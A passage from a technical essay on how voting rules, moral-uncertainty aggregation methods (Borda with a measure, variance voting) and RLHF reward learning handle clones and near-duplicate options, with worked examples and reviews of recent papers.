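| Ballots | Ranking, best option first |
|---|---|
| 24 | a, b, c, d |
| 24 | b, a, c, d |
| 24 | d, a, b, c |
| 25 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four ballots separate a and b, so α is 0.04. The first count is a 26, b 26, c 25 and d 24. Option d drops out, then c, and a beats b by 75 to 26. If b is not on the ballot, 24 of its ballots go to a and two go to d, which then has 26. Option c drops out with 25, its ballots go to d, and d beats a by 51 to 50. If a is removed instead, b loses to d in the same way. Under instant runoff, adding an exact clone of a losing option can't make either of them win.

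His example for ranked pairs and the Schulze method works differently. In a version with 260 ballots, 13 of them (5 per cent) separate a and b. Option c beats a by 8, but b beats c by 12 and a beats b by 240. Ranked pairs fixes a above b and b above c, so it skips c's victory over a, and a wins. Removing b makes c the winner, while removing a instead elects d, which beats b by 2. The Schulze method elects the same option in each case. An exact clone of a would lose to c by the same margin as a does, so its presence could not help a against c. Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule does better with four or more options.

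With three options the results are more favourable, provided that the rule returns a single winner. Instant runoff is weakly independent for α up to 1/3 and fails above that. The proof has two cases. If one of the near-clones drops out first, removing it beforehand would not have changed the result. Otherwise the outsider c drops out first, so at most a third of the ballots rank c first. At most another third rank c between the near-clones a and b, and the rest rank c last. Whichever of a and b ranks first on more of the ballots with c in the middle then gets at least half of all ballots in a two-way vote against c.

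With three options, ranked pairs and the Schulze method are weakly independent for any α. If there is no cycle, removing a losing option doesn't change the winner. If there is a cycle, let a and b be the near-clones, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If c wins, removing b leaves c the winner, because c beats a. If a or b wins, removing a leaves b the winner, because b beats c. The proof doesn't use the fact that a and b are close, and Delemazure says this is more a result about removing losers than about near-clones.

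The same is true of his results for larger elections. If there is a Condorcet winner, at most one member of any pair can be that winner, and removing the other doesn't change the result under any rule that elects Condorcet winners. He extends this to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. When the number of voters is odd and the Smith set has at most three members, a rule is weakly independent for any α if it always elects from the Smith set and its result doesn't change when options outside the set are removed. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method meet both conditions, but instant runoff is not among the rules he lists. He cites studies of real elections which found that most large electorates have a Condorcet winner and most of the others have a Smith set of two or three.

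Nobody knows whether the same would hold for extrapolated values. If the endpoints differ mainly in one respect and each run prefers endpoints near its own, then barring ties there is a Condorcet winner (Delemazure mentions such *single-peaked* preferences). Cycles arise more easily if the endpoints differ in several respects.

### Variants that are simply worse

On the 21 ballots, b is an inferior version of a, since it loses to a and does worse than a against c. Adding b does no harm there, but removing a and expecting b to do equally well causes problems.

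In *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, Goto (2026) studies how voters order a pair of exact clones. Goto assumes that, among voters who agree about the original options, a fixed share p ranks the original above its new clone, and asks which scoring rules then keep the same winners among the original options.

If p is 1, everybody ranks the newcomer just below the original, so the newcomer gets no first places and plurality passes. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, some scoring rules pass with up to three options. When p is at least 1/2, one such rule uses plurality for two options and awards 1, 1 − p and 0 points for three. At p = 1/2, the three-option points are the Borda points divided by two. With four or more options, only the trivial rule, under which everything ties, passes, whatever the value of p in that range.

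This makes the earlier result of Freeman and colleagues against scoring rules more specific. Plurality is safe from variants that even their own side considers worse than the original, but A2 and A3 are not such variants, since 38 runs rank one of them first. Goto also proves that plurality is the only rule that treats voters and options equally, is consistent (two groups of voters that agree on some winners elect exactly those when combined), and never changes its set of winners when somebody adds a clone that every voter ranks just below the original.

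*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a randomized rule. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no option has a positive expected margin against a random draw from the lottery. The paper extends the rule to uncertain comparisons and uses it to compare AI models. A "weaker clone" is a model that is indistinguishable from an existing one or strictly inferior to it, such as an old version. Adding one doesn't change the result for the original models.

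Randomization may also be a way around the impossibility. Delemazure suggests requiring only that an option's chance of winning change by no more than some function of α when a near-clone is removed, but leaves this for future work. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice meets such a requirement. If x is removed, an option z outside the pair gains only on ballots that rank x first and z second. All of those ballots separate x from its near-clone y, so z's chance rises by at most α. The 21-ballot proof doesn't apply to this rule because the rule doesn't follow the majority between two options, which many people would count against it.

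### Elections, skaters and group statements

Delemazure tests the rules on three collections of rankings. The first has 1,070 local elections in Scotland, with 3 to 14 candidates each. They elect several people at a time, so parties often run more than one candidate. He keeps only complete rankings, which leaves between 43 and 2,905 ballots per election. The second has 48 figure skating contests in which 7 to 9 judges rank 14 to 30 skaters. The third has 2,581 deliberations. In each, five people ranked four group statements that a language model had written from their individual opinions on a topic such as climate change or a universal basic income.

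No Scottish election contains a pair of exact clones, even among candidates of the same party. The closest pair in an election has an α of 0.24 on average and a β of 0.44. If the two candidates must come from different parties, the averages rise to 0.45 and 0.9. Among the pairs with an α of at most 0.2, 99.4 per cent belong to the same party, which is some evidence that the measure identifies the pairs one would expect.

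The judges largely agree, and their rankings produce exact clones in 22 of the 48 skating contests. This agreement can make α misleading. If all the judges give the same ranking, the skaters in first and third place are never adjacent, so their α is 1, even though their β is only 1 in a field of up to 30.

Exact clones turn up in 36.5 per cent of the deliberations. Delemazure drew a million random profiles of the same size and found them in only 17.3 per cent, so the small numbers of voters and options explain only part of the figure. Many of the groups were close to unanimous, and the statements were often similar because the model wrote them from the same opinions. Of the three collections, this one is probably the most like a list of endpoints, because a single process generated all the options from the same starting material.

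He then removes options and checks whether the outcome still holds. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which removing either member leaves the result intact under the full requirement. Near-clones here are pairs with α above 0 and at most 0.2.

| Rule | Statements: exact clones | Statements: near-clones | Statements: all pairs | Scottish elections: near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100 | 85 | 62 | 94 |
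| Ranked pairs | 100 | 83 | 62 | 94 |
| Plurality | 91 | 73 | 48 | 84 |
| Borda | 91 | 71 | 54 | 84 |

The caption of Delemazure's table describes these numbers as the proportions of cases where the rules "break" the axioms, but they must be the proportions where the rules satisfy them, because instant runoff scores 100 per cent on exact clones, where it provably never fails. In the skating contests, all four rules pass for every near-clone pair, because there is usually a clear winner.

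The two rules that are independent of exact clones also do better on near-clones, by 10 to 14 percentage points, and they do better the closer the pair is. But in the deliberations, a single dissenting voter hurts their performance considerably. With five voters, an α of 0.2 means that exactly one person separates the pair, and that person can decide any 3-to-2 vote. The same rules reach 94 per cent in the Scottish elections, probably because there are far more ballots. A procedure that ends with a handful of delegates would be more like the deliberations than the elections.

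All four rules satisfy the weak requirement for at least 90 per cent of pairs in every collection, however far apart the two options are. In the deliberations, instant runoff violates the requirement for 3 per cent of the pairs that no voter ranks together, and for 5 per cent of those that two voters in five rank apart. Pairs that no voter ranks together often consist of a clear favourite and a clear loser, and the loser can always be removed without breaking the requirement. Delemazure concludes that the weak version may be too weak to mean much in practice.

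His figures also come from voters and candidates who were not trying to exploit near-duplicates. Someone who could freely add endpoints to a list might look for a pattern like the one with 101 ballots, and the average over ordinary pairs is weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

### Searching a list for near-duplicates

Merging or discounting near-duplicates requires finding them first. *Discovering Consistent Subelections* (Janeczko, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find the largest group of voters who rank some set of s options consecutively. A ballot with m options contains only m − s + 1 blocks of s consecutive options, so a computer can list every block on every ballot and count which set appears most often. This takes a few seconds for several hundred voters and options. For pairs, the method is equivalent to finding the smallest α.

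In a data set of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the method picks out egg and cucumber roll, the only two vegetarian kinds. 38.5 per cent of people rank them together, compared with an average of 20 per cent for a pair among ten options. In a 2017 field experiment in Grenoble on the French presidential election, 46.7 per cent ranked the far-left candidates Nathalie Arthaud and Philippe Poutou together. Both pairs make sense, but they are far from being clones, with an α of 0.615 and 0.533 respectively.

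Searching by the worst ballot is harder. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that deciding whether a q-approximate clone of a given size exists is NP-complete (and so also NP-hard). They do give a method that works well when q is small:

1. Pick one ballot and guess which options are the highest and lowest members of the set. Every option between them is either a member or an intruder, and there can be at most q intruders.
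2. Look for a ballot that spreads the remaining options too widely. Either the top or the bottom one on that ballot must be an intruder, so try removing each.
3. Repeat until no such ballot is left or too few options remain. Each starting guess leads to at most 2^q branches.

Dividing the whole list into groups of near-clones is harder still. A fast method exists for exact clones, but for q-approximate clones with no limit on q, the problem is NP-complete even if no group may have more than three members, and NP-hard even with only 17 ballots. As with a single group, there is a method that works well when q is small. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend heuristics, such as software for integer programming. These results concern the worst cases, so a list of a few dozen endpoints might cause no trouble. The user still has to choose how large a group may be and how much separation to allow,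 and different choices will divide a chain of similar endpoints in different places.

Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, get a less favourable result when voters only approve or disapprove. Exact clones are then options with the same supporters, and the distance between two options is the number of voters who approve only one of them. Grouping exact clones is easy, but grouping becomes NP-complete once a distance of 1 is allowed within a group. Two options that hardly anyone approves also look like near-clones by this measure, even if no voter approves both, so the paper suggests comparing only options with similar numbers of approvals. Swapping the roles of voters and options lets the same search find voters with nearly identical ballots, so it can be used for near-duplicate delegates too.

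## The Borda count with a measure on options

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask what someone should do when they don't know which moral view is right. They ran into the clone problem after borrowing the Borda rule from voting theory. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, treats moral views as voters and weights each by the person's credence in it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) develop the idea further in *Moral Uncertainty*. The Borda rule can combine views that only rank the available acts, without specifying how much better one is than another. An extrapolation procedure could use the same method, with endpoints as the options, runs as the voters and the share of runs in place of credence.

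### Why they chose the Borda rule

Plain Borda rewards an option for having inferior copies, so the choice may seem odd. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord know about ranked pairs and the Schulze method, but they reject all rules that always elect the Condorcet winner because they violate a requirement called Updating Consistency. Suppose act x comes out ahead of act y, and the person then gains credence in a view that ranks x above y, while the credences in all other views shrink in proportion. Then x should stay ahead of y.

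In their example, a commander called Jane has to bring aid to a town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (H), bomb an ammunition factory (F), set out without any advance attack (S), or give her soldiers much heavier weapons (W). She is unsure between five moral views:

| Ranking, best act first | Credence at first | Credence later |
|---|---|---|
| H, F, S, W | 5/16 | 5/20 |
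| W, H, F, S | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| W, H, S, F | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| F, S, W, H | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| S, W, F, H | 1/16 | 5/20 |

At first, minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all choose W. Jane then hears new arguments for the fifth view, and her credence in it rises to 5/20. All three rules now choose F, which the fifth view ranks below W. The Borda rule's choice moves from H to W, which the fifth view ranks above H.

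Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, adding voters who share a ranking can make the outcome worse by that ranking. For extrapolated values, fifty more runs reaching one endpoint could make the outcome worse by that endpoint's own ranking. According to MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, scoring rules are the only plausible, commonly discussed rules that avoid this problem. But Freeman and colleagues showed that no scoring rule is independent of clones unless it makes everything tie, so the Borda rule as it stands avoids Moulin's problem but is not independent of clones.

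MacAskill sets aside the common complaint that voters can easily manipulate the Borda rule by misstating their rankings. The voters here are moral theories, which can't misstate their rankings, and the person deciding already knows what those rankings are. That seems right for the voters, but whoever writes the list of options could still manipulate the result.

### A size for every option

An example that MacAskill owes to Graham Oddie shows the problem. A runaway train is heading for five workers. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train towards one worker on another track, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks switching first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30 per cent credence in a simple Kantian view, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two tied. She has the remaining 30 per cent in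 a more sophisticated Kantian view, which ranks doing nothing first, then switching, then pushing.

To calculate an option's Borda score, MacAskill takes the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it on each view, multiplies by the credence in that view, and adds up the results. In a trolley case with credences in per cent, switching scores 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90. Now suppose Sophie can flick the switch to the left or to the right, and every view ranks the two equally. Doing nothing then scores 60 and each way of switching scores 50, so adding a second, equivalent way to switch changes the recommended option to doing nothing, which lets the five workers die. MacAskill writes that this objection would be "devastating" if it succeeded.

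His answer, which Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to him, is to replace the number of options with their size. A *measure* gives every set of options a size of at least 0, and the set of all options has size 1. If two sets don't overlap, their combined size is the sum of their sizes. Dividing an option therefore divides its size too. The score becomes

S(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · [ μ(options that view i ranks below x) − μ(options that view i ranks above x) ]

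where cᵢ is the credence in view i and μ is the measure. Options that a view ranks level with x count on neither side. The score also equals the weighted average of x's pairwise margins, with each opponent weighted by its size.

If each of Sophie's three options has size 1/3, switching scores 16⅔, doing nothing 13⅓ and pushing −30. Dividing switching into left and right changes no scores, whether each has size 1/6 or the division is uneven. This isn't a scoring rule in the sense of the earlier proof, because an option's points depend on which options are below it as well as on its position.

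The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. If the options below x have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total size is 1/2. This could help with moral views that contain an adjustable number, such as the weight of animal welfare, since all the variants of a view could split one fixed total size.

### The hundred runs with sizes

In the example with 100 runs, suppose B and C each have size 1/3 and the three A endpoints each have size 1/9. The first column of scores below is for ballots that all tie the A endpoints, and the second is for the strict rankings in the original example.

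| Endpoint | Size | Score if the A endpoints are level | Score with strict rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/9 | 13.3 | 27.1 |
| A2 | 1/9 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| A3 | 1/9 | 13.3 | −0.9 |
| B | 1/3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| C | 1/3 | −30.0 | −30.0 |

The first column has the same numbers as the trolley case because the pairwise margins happen to be the same. B wins, as it does under plain Borda when the three endpoints are merged into one. So the measure does what MacAskill wanted as long as nobody cares about the difference between the copies.

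With strict rankings, A1 wins. It still gets 13.3 from its comparisons with B and C, but it also gains 60/9, or 6.7, from ranking above A2 on 80 ballots and below it on 20, and 7.1 from its margin of 64 over A3. MacAskill's example has two options that are tied on every view, whereas Tideman's clones only have to be next to each other on every ballot. Endpoints of separate runs are more likely to be clones of Tideman's kind, since someone may care about even small differences between value systems.

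The measure does limit how much an option can gain in this way. Suppose options a and b each have size 1/2, and someone adds copies of b that every ballot ranks immediately below b. The original b and its copies split b's half equally. With one copy, b beats a if more than 37.5 per cent of the ballots rank b above a. More copies lower this threshold, but never below 25 per cent. Under plain Borda, b can win with a single favourable ballot if there are enough copies.

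One could remove the rest of the advantage by ignoring comparisons inside a cluster until that cluster has won. But this requires knowing where each cluster ends. One benefit of the measure, according to MacAskill, is that the exact way of dividing up the options would no longer be crucial.

### Where the sizes come from

In 2014, MacAskill left the choice of measure open. He listed four candidates:

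- a uniform measure over all possible positions and velocities of particles;
- a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a possible world in some fixed language;
- the principle of maximum entropy, which generalizes the idea of treating possibilities equally when there is no reason to favour one;
- a person's own probabilities before seeing any evidence.

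He thought that defending one of them would take volumes, and that an intuitive sense of size was enough in practice. For example, Tim picking up a cup covers more possibilities than Tim picking up a cup filled with whisky at 2am on a particular date. That intuition may be enough for the two ways of moving a switch, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one value system to be larger than another.

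The choice of measure can decide the outcome. In the trolley case, switching beats doing nothing if pushing has a measure above 2/7 and loses if it is below, however the rest is divided between switching and doing nothing. The same threshold applies to the 100 runs when the A endpoints are tied. B wins if C's measure is above 2/7 and the A endpoints win if it is below, although C itself can never win. Copies can change the result under plain Borda because it in effect gives every option the same measure. Separating the three A endpoints cuts C's measure from 1/3, which is above the threshold, to 1/5, which is below it.

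Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that perhaps every natural measure would make the result depend implausibly on irrelevant empirical features of the situation. In the trolley case, for example, if an option's size is a matter of physical possibilities, a lower railing on the bridge would give Sophie more ways of pushing the man, and this could decide whether she should flick the switch. Tarsney also objects that the Borda rule treats steps in a ranking as if they were distances, and so implicitly gives amounts to views that only rank options.

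His alternative is Richard McKelvey's version of the uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers. When there are no ties, option X covers option Y if X beats both Y and every option that Y beats. The rule uses only pairwise majorities, so it needs no measure. In the example with 100 runs, it keeps only A1, which beats all the others. If the three A endpoints are merged, it keeps only A.

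Tarsney claims that his rule mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods, and the rule does well in Jane's case. At first the uncovered set is H, F and W. When the fifth view gains credence, the set becomes H, S and W, so S, the view's favourite, enters and F, which the view ranks third, drops out. But the rule eliminates only one of the four acts each time, and Jane still has to choose among the other three.

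The 2020 book came out after Tarsney's article, but its discussion of the measure essentially repeats the 2014 answer and doesn't reply to this objection. It also discusses whether the score should cover only the options available in a particular decision ("Narrow") or all conceivable options ("Broad"). MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer the Narrow version, partly because nobody could work out the total size of all conceivable options above and below a given one.

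Under the Narrow version, removing a losing option can change the winner, even with a measure on options. In one of their cases, a manager has 30 per cent credence in a view that ranks three job applicants in the order a, b, c, another 30 per cent in one that ranks them b, c, a, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them c, a, b. Applicant c wins, but if a is no longer available, b beats c by 60 to 40. Under the Broad version, removing a losing applicant wouldn't change the winner. Likewise, a score that covered every conceivable value system wouldn't depend on which endpoints somebody had listed, but it would need a measure on all value systems.

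Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, suggests deriving the measure from the ballots. He studies rules that choose the option with the highest weighted average of pairwise margins, as the Borda rule does once it has a measure. His weights can depend on the profile, so an option that every voter ranks below some other option can have weight zero, and a cluster of clones can share one weight. The rule he works out in detail, "Pluri-Borda", weights each option by its share of first places. This is a possible answer to Tarsney, because the weights depend only on the voters' preferences.

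In the example, C's weight would be 0.15, so the A side wins whether its endpoints are merged or separate. Copies that nobody ranks first have no weight and can't help their original, but copies that some voters rank first still can. Suppose 55 ballots rank a > b1 > b2, 25 rank b1 > b2 > a, and 20 rank b2 > b1 > a. If b1 and b2 are merged, a wins. If they are separate, b1 beats a by 6.5 to 4.5, even though a majority ranks a first. Nehring doesn't claim that these weights are ideal.

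### Views that give amounts

Some views imply how much better one option is than another, as well as how the options rank. A utilitarian view might imply that the difference in value between x and y is three times as large as the difference between y and z. The Borda rule ignores this information. Using it requires choosing a scale for each view before adding up the values, because multiplying all of a view's values by ten would describe the same view.

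Ted Lockhart proposed treating the distance between the best and worst options as equal for every view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this gives too much influence to views that divide options into only two classes. They imagine that Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best option is saving 10 billion lives and whose worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a view that absolutely forbids lying. If Lockhart's scale is applied to all possible decisions, one lie is as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, so she mustn't lie to a murderer to save her family.

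They propose making the variance equal instead, which they call *variance voting*. For each view, one subtracts the average value of the options from each option's value and divides by the standard deviation, then weights the results by credence and adds them across views. The book defends this as giving views with equal credence "equal say". In one argument, each view is a point in a space with one dimension per option. The standard deviation corresponds to the view's distance from the nearest view that values all options equally and so never affects a decision. Views with equal standard deviations are therefore equally far from having no influence.

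The standard deviation also depends on how many options there are. If a view gives three options the values 1, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.47. Adding two more copies of one of the zero options lowers it to 0.40. The scaled distance between the best option and the others then rises by about 18 per cent, from 2.12 to 2.5, although the view has not changed. With one option at 1 and 99 at 0, the distance is about 10.

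Adding copies of an option can therefore make it lose. Suppose one view, with credence 0.54, gives y the value 1 and gives x and z the value 0. Another, with credence 0.46, gives x the value 1 and the others 0. With one copy of each option, the two views have the same standard deviation and y wins. If y comes in three copies, the gap between a view's favorite and the other options, divided by the view's standard deviation, shrinks to 2.04 for the first view and grows to 2.5 for the second. After weighting by credence, x has 1.15 and each copy of y has 1.10, so x wins.

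MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give a similar example. Two views value four options at 18, 16, 6, 0 and at 10, 4, 4, 22, and both have a variance of 54. If the last option is divided into two identical ones, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second view loses influence when the two are rescaled to equal variance. (The division doesn't affect Lockhart's range, which depends only on the best and worst values.) Their solution is again the measure. Each original option has size 1/4, so the two copies of the last one get 1/8 each. The averages and variances are weighted by size, which keeps both variances at 54.

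Variance voting handles near-duplicates better than the Borda rule because small differences in value have small effects. Suppose a view gives A, B and C, each of size 1/3, the values 1, 0.5 and 0. If A is split into three equally sized versions, A1, A2 and A3, with the values 1, 0.99 and 0.98, the scaled distances grow by only about 1 per cent. Under the Borda rule, a view that barely favours A1 over A2 has the same effect as one that favours it strongly.

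But the measure has even more influence in variance voting, because it affects how much each view counts. If a view gives one option the value 1 and all others 0, the scaled distance between the favourite and the others is 2.12 when the favourite has size 1/3, and 3.18 when it has size 1/9. A view whose favourite is a small, narrowly defined option therefore gains influence, unless other considerations justify a larger size. Tarsney's doubts about finding a natural measure seem to apply to variance voting as well.

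None of this arises if all views already share a scale. One can then maximize expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. As Tarsney describes the rule in another paper, an option's value is the probability-weighted sum of its choiceworthiness across the views. Other options don't appear in that sum, so adding or removing copies of an option doesn't change any option's value, and a copy always ties with the original.

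This is the default rule in the 2020 book, which turns to the Borda rule and variance voting when no common scale exists. The book gives an example of why a common scale can be hard to find. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose prioritarianism takes the square root of each person's years of life, and a drug can give people nine more years. The utilitarian benefit is always 9 units, but the prioritarian benefit is 1 unit for someone who has lived 16 years and about 0.54 for someone who has lived 64. Equating the two theories' benefits makes a prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and almost 17 in the second.

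## Weights that similar endpoints share

MacAskill's measure keeps duplicates from gaining through number alone, but someone has to supply the size of each option. One way is to place the options in a space where distance represents difference and let nearby options share weight. Most work on this approach concerns training and testing language models, where near-copies are a practical problem. The constructions apply to any list of items with distances between them, including endpoints, though whether copies should share weight at all is a separate question.

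### How copies shift a learned reward

Developers of language models commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People see two answers to a question and pick the better one. From many such comparisons, an algorithm learns a *reward function*, which gives every answer a number, and the developers then train the model to produce answers with high numbers. The usual assumption is that a person who gives answers x and y the rewards r(x) and r(y) picks x with probability

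P(x over y) = exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + exp r(y))

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and when the gap is large, the option with the higher reward is nearly certain to be chosen. The standard algorithm fits the single reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, with a small penalty for extreme rewards.

Since people disagree, fitting one function to all their choices also aggregates their preferences. With enough comparisons of every pair, the learned rewards rank the answers by *average win rate*, the share of comparisons an answer wins against each opponent, averaged over all the answers on the list. This is another form of the Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the result in which the opponents come from the process that generated the answers, so an answer's score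 depends on which opponents that process produces most often.

They point out that a language model tends to repeat the same few answers in different words, so the number of variants of an answer reflects the sampling as much as anybody's preferences, as it does with repeated runs. They also note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which turns the rule into Copeland's. That doesn't solve the problem, because Copeland's rule suffers from crowding.

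Procaccia and colleagues use an example with three answers to prove that the standard algorithm is sensitive to copies. Of the annotators, 40 per cent rank the answers a, b, c, 30 per cent rank them c, a, b, and 30 per cent rank them b, c, a, with the same gap in reward at each step. If each answer counts as winning half the time against itself, the win rates total 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead of a, by 2.14 to 2.04, because b beats c 64 per cent of the time and a beats it only 45 per cent of the time. Adding a second way to flick the switch changed the result of the trolley case in the same way.

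### Weight from the space around an option

Procaccia and colleagues call an algorithm *robust to approximate clones* if, for any list of options and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding one option within ε of an existing one gives those two options rewards within δ of each other and changes no other option's reward by more than δ. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data equal the true ones. It is stricter than Tideman's criterion in that it covers every reward, not only the winner. It also measures closeness by content rather than on the ballots.

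Exact copies are easy to merge in advance. Merging near-copies in advance doesn't meet the condition, because any fixed threshold for merging leaves an abrupt change at the threshold. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each option by the amount of space around it. Let S be the space of all possible options. The weight w(x) of a listed option x is the fraction of S that lies closer to x than to any other listed option, with ties split evenly. The regions that this creates make up a *Voronoi diagram*. The weighted algorithm chooses the rewards that minimize

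−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log P(x over y) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

where p(x, y) is the share of the time that x beats y in the data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum runs over pairs of listed options and the second over single options. The resulting rewards rank the options by a *weighted average win rate*:

W(x) = Σ w(y) p(x, y), summed over the listed options y

This is MacAskill's score on a different scale. If each option's size is its Voronoi weight, and his score S(x) uses margins expressed as fractions, then W(x) = (1 + S(x))/2. The Voronoi weight is thus one possible way to set the sizes. Procaccia and colleagues also show that their algorithm approximates what the standard one would do if the list contained every option in the space, with the nearest listed option standing in for each missing one. That resembles the Broad version of the Borda rule, which MacAskill, Bykvist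 and Ord thought nobody could calculate.

Suppose the space is a unit square with options at three of its corners, and someone adds a near-copy of the option at (1,1).

| Option | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1) | not listed | 0.395 |

The two options near the top-right corner now have a combined weight of 0.42, up from 0.375, so the other corners lose little weight. They would lose even less if the copy were closer. The copy has almost all of the pair's weight because it lies between (1,1) and the rest of the square. This split hardly affects the ranking, because an option's weight determines how much other options gain by beating it, and options outside the pair do about equally well against either member.

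The proof that the weighted algorithm is robust also assumes that nobody's reward differs between two options by more than some constant K times the distance between them. People then choose between near-copies almost at random, so an option gains next to nothing by beating its own copies. In the 100 runs, however, A1 beats A2 on 80 of 100 ballots no matter how similar the two are, which helped it win under the measure. The theorem doesn't cover runs that return strict rankings, though it would cover runs whose choices become less predictable as the options become more alike.

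The guarantee also covers only one added option at a time, and ε depends on the options already listed. In the proof, ε is proportional to δ², so halving the tolerance δ requires the copy to be within a quarter of the distance.

### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried both algorithms on answers to a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They had a small language model, gpt-4o-mini, write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and they had the same model play the annotators. They told it to act as one of three types of visitor:

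| Share of visitors | Really likes | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One data set of 1,000 comparisons used three topics, romance, art and food. A second, of the same size, added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which are close to the descriptions of food. Under the standard algorithm, romance had the highest average reward in the first data set and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted algorithm, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both data sets.

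This population has the same structure as the theoretical example, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. So the test is evidence that the effect occurs with neural networks and noisy judgements as well as with exact win rates, but not that it is common. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct topics. The test had no human participants and did not meet the theorem's assumption of many comparisons of every pair, since each description appeared in only one comparison.

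The test required choosing a specific space S. The researchers turned each description into a long list of numbers, scattered 100,000 random points in a high-dimensional cube, and counted how many landed nearest to each description. They acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. They repeated the test with a narrower space around the actual descriptions, and romance again kept the highest reward in both data sets.

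### What a cluster can keep

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies the weights themselves. Its main application is benchmarks that combine an AI model's scores on many tasks. If two tasks test nearly the same skill, counting both in full favours models that are good at it. The tasks correspond to voters, so the items that share weight are more like delegates than options.

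Weights that serve as votes or probabilities have to be reasonable for each item separately, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that Voronoi weights are not. In the square, (1,1) gets a weight of 0.025 and its near-copy gets 0.395. When the copy is at a small distance e from the corner, the corner's weight is e/4, which shrinks towards zero as the copy moves closer. But if the two coincide, they tie and each gets 0.1875. Adding an item very close to an existing one can therefore remove nearly all of the existing item's weight.

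The weights also depend on where the space ends. Take items at 0, 0.1 and 1 on a line. If the space runs from 0 to 1, their Voronoi weights are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. If it runs from −10 to 10, they are about 0.50, 0.03 and 0.47, so the larger weight in the similar pair moves from the item at 0.1 to the item at 0. The space of all value systems has no obvious boundary.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose five conditions for a better rule:

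- *Positivity:* every item has a weight above zero.
- *Symmetry:* items that could trade places without changing any distance have equal weights.
- *Clone fairness:* items that are close together have similar weights.
- *Continuity:* moving the items slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- *Locality:* adding a near-copy of an item hardly changes the weights of items farther from it than some distance α.

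They show that clone fairness conflicts with another natural requirement, that a cluster keep its total weight however many members it has. Two items, o and u, each have weight 1/2 by symmetry. If u is replaced with two items a short distance apart and equally far from o, and the cluster keeps its half, each of the two gets 1/4. If one of these is then replaced with two items that are much closer together still, that pair has to keep its 1/4, so each of its members gets 1/8, while the undivided item near them still has 1/4.

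As the group of three shrinks towards a single point, the items become arbitrarily similar, but their weights stay near 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which breaks clone fairness. If the three were instead at the corners of a small equilateral triangle, all equally far from o, symmetry would give each of them 1/6. The two arrangements are almost identical when the group is small enough, so continuity fails too.

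The same choice comes up with the three A endpoints if A1 and A2 are extremely close and A3 is slightly different from both. Protecting the total weight of every cluster, including small clusters inside larger ones, would give A3 half of the A side's weight, while treating all near-copies alike would give it a third. Berriaud and Wattenhofer choose equal treatment but keep locality, so a tight pair may take weight from its near neighbours but not from distant items. If B and C are farther away than α, adding a near-copy of A1 leaves their weights almost unchanged, so the A side's total is also almost unchanged.

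### Local voting

The rule that Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct uses a radius r. Draw a ball of radius r around every item. Each point of space inside at least one ball has one vote, which it divides equally among the items within r of it. An item's weight is its share of all the votes:

g(x) = (1/V) ∫ 1/N(z) dz, over all points z in the ball around x

Here V is the volume that the balls cover together, and N(z) is the number of items within r of z. These "voters" are points in space, not delegates.

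On a line, the balls are intervals. The items at 0, 0.1 and 1 get these weights:

| Radius | Item at 0 | Item at 0.1 | Item at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

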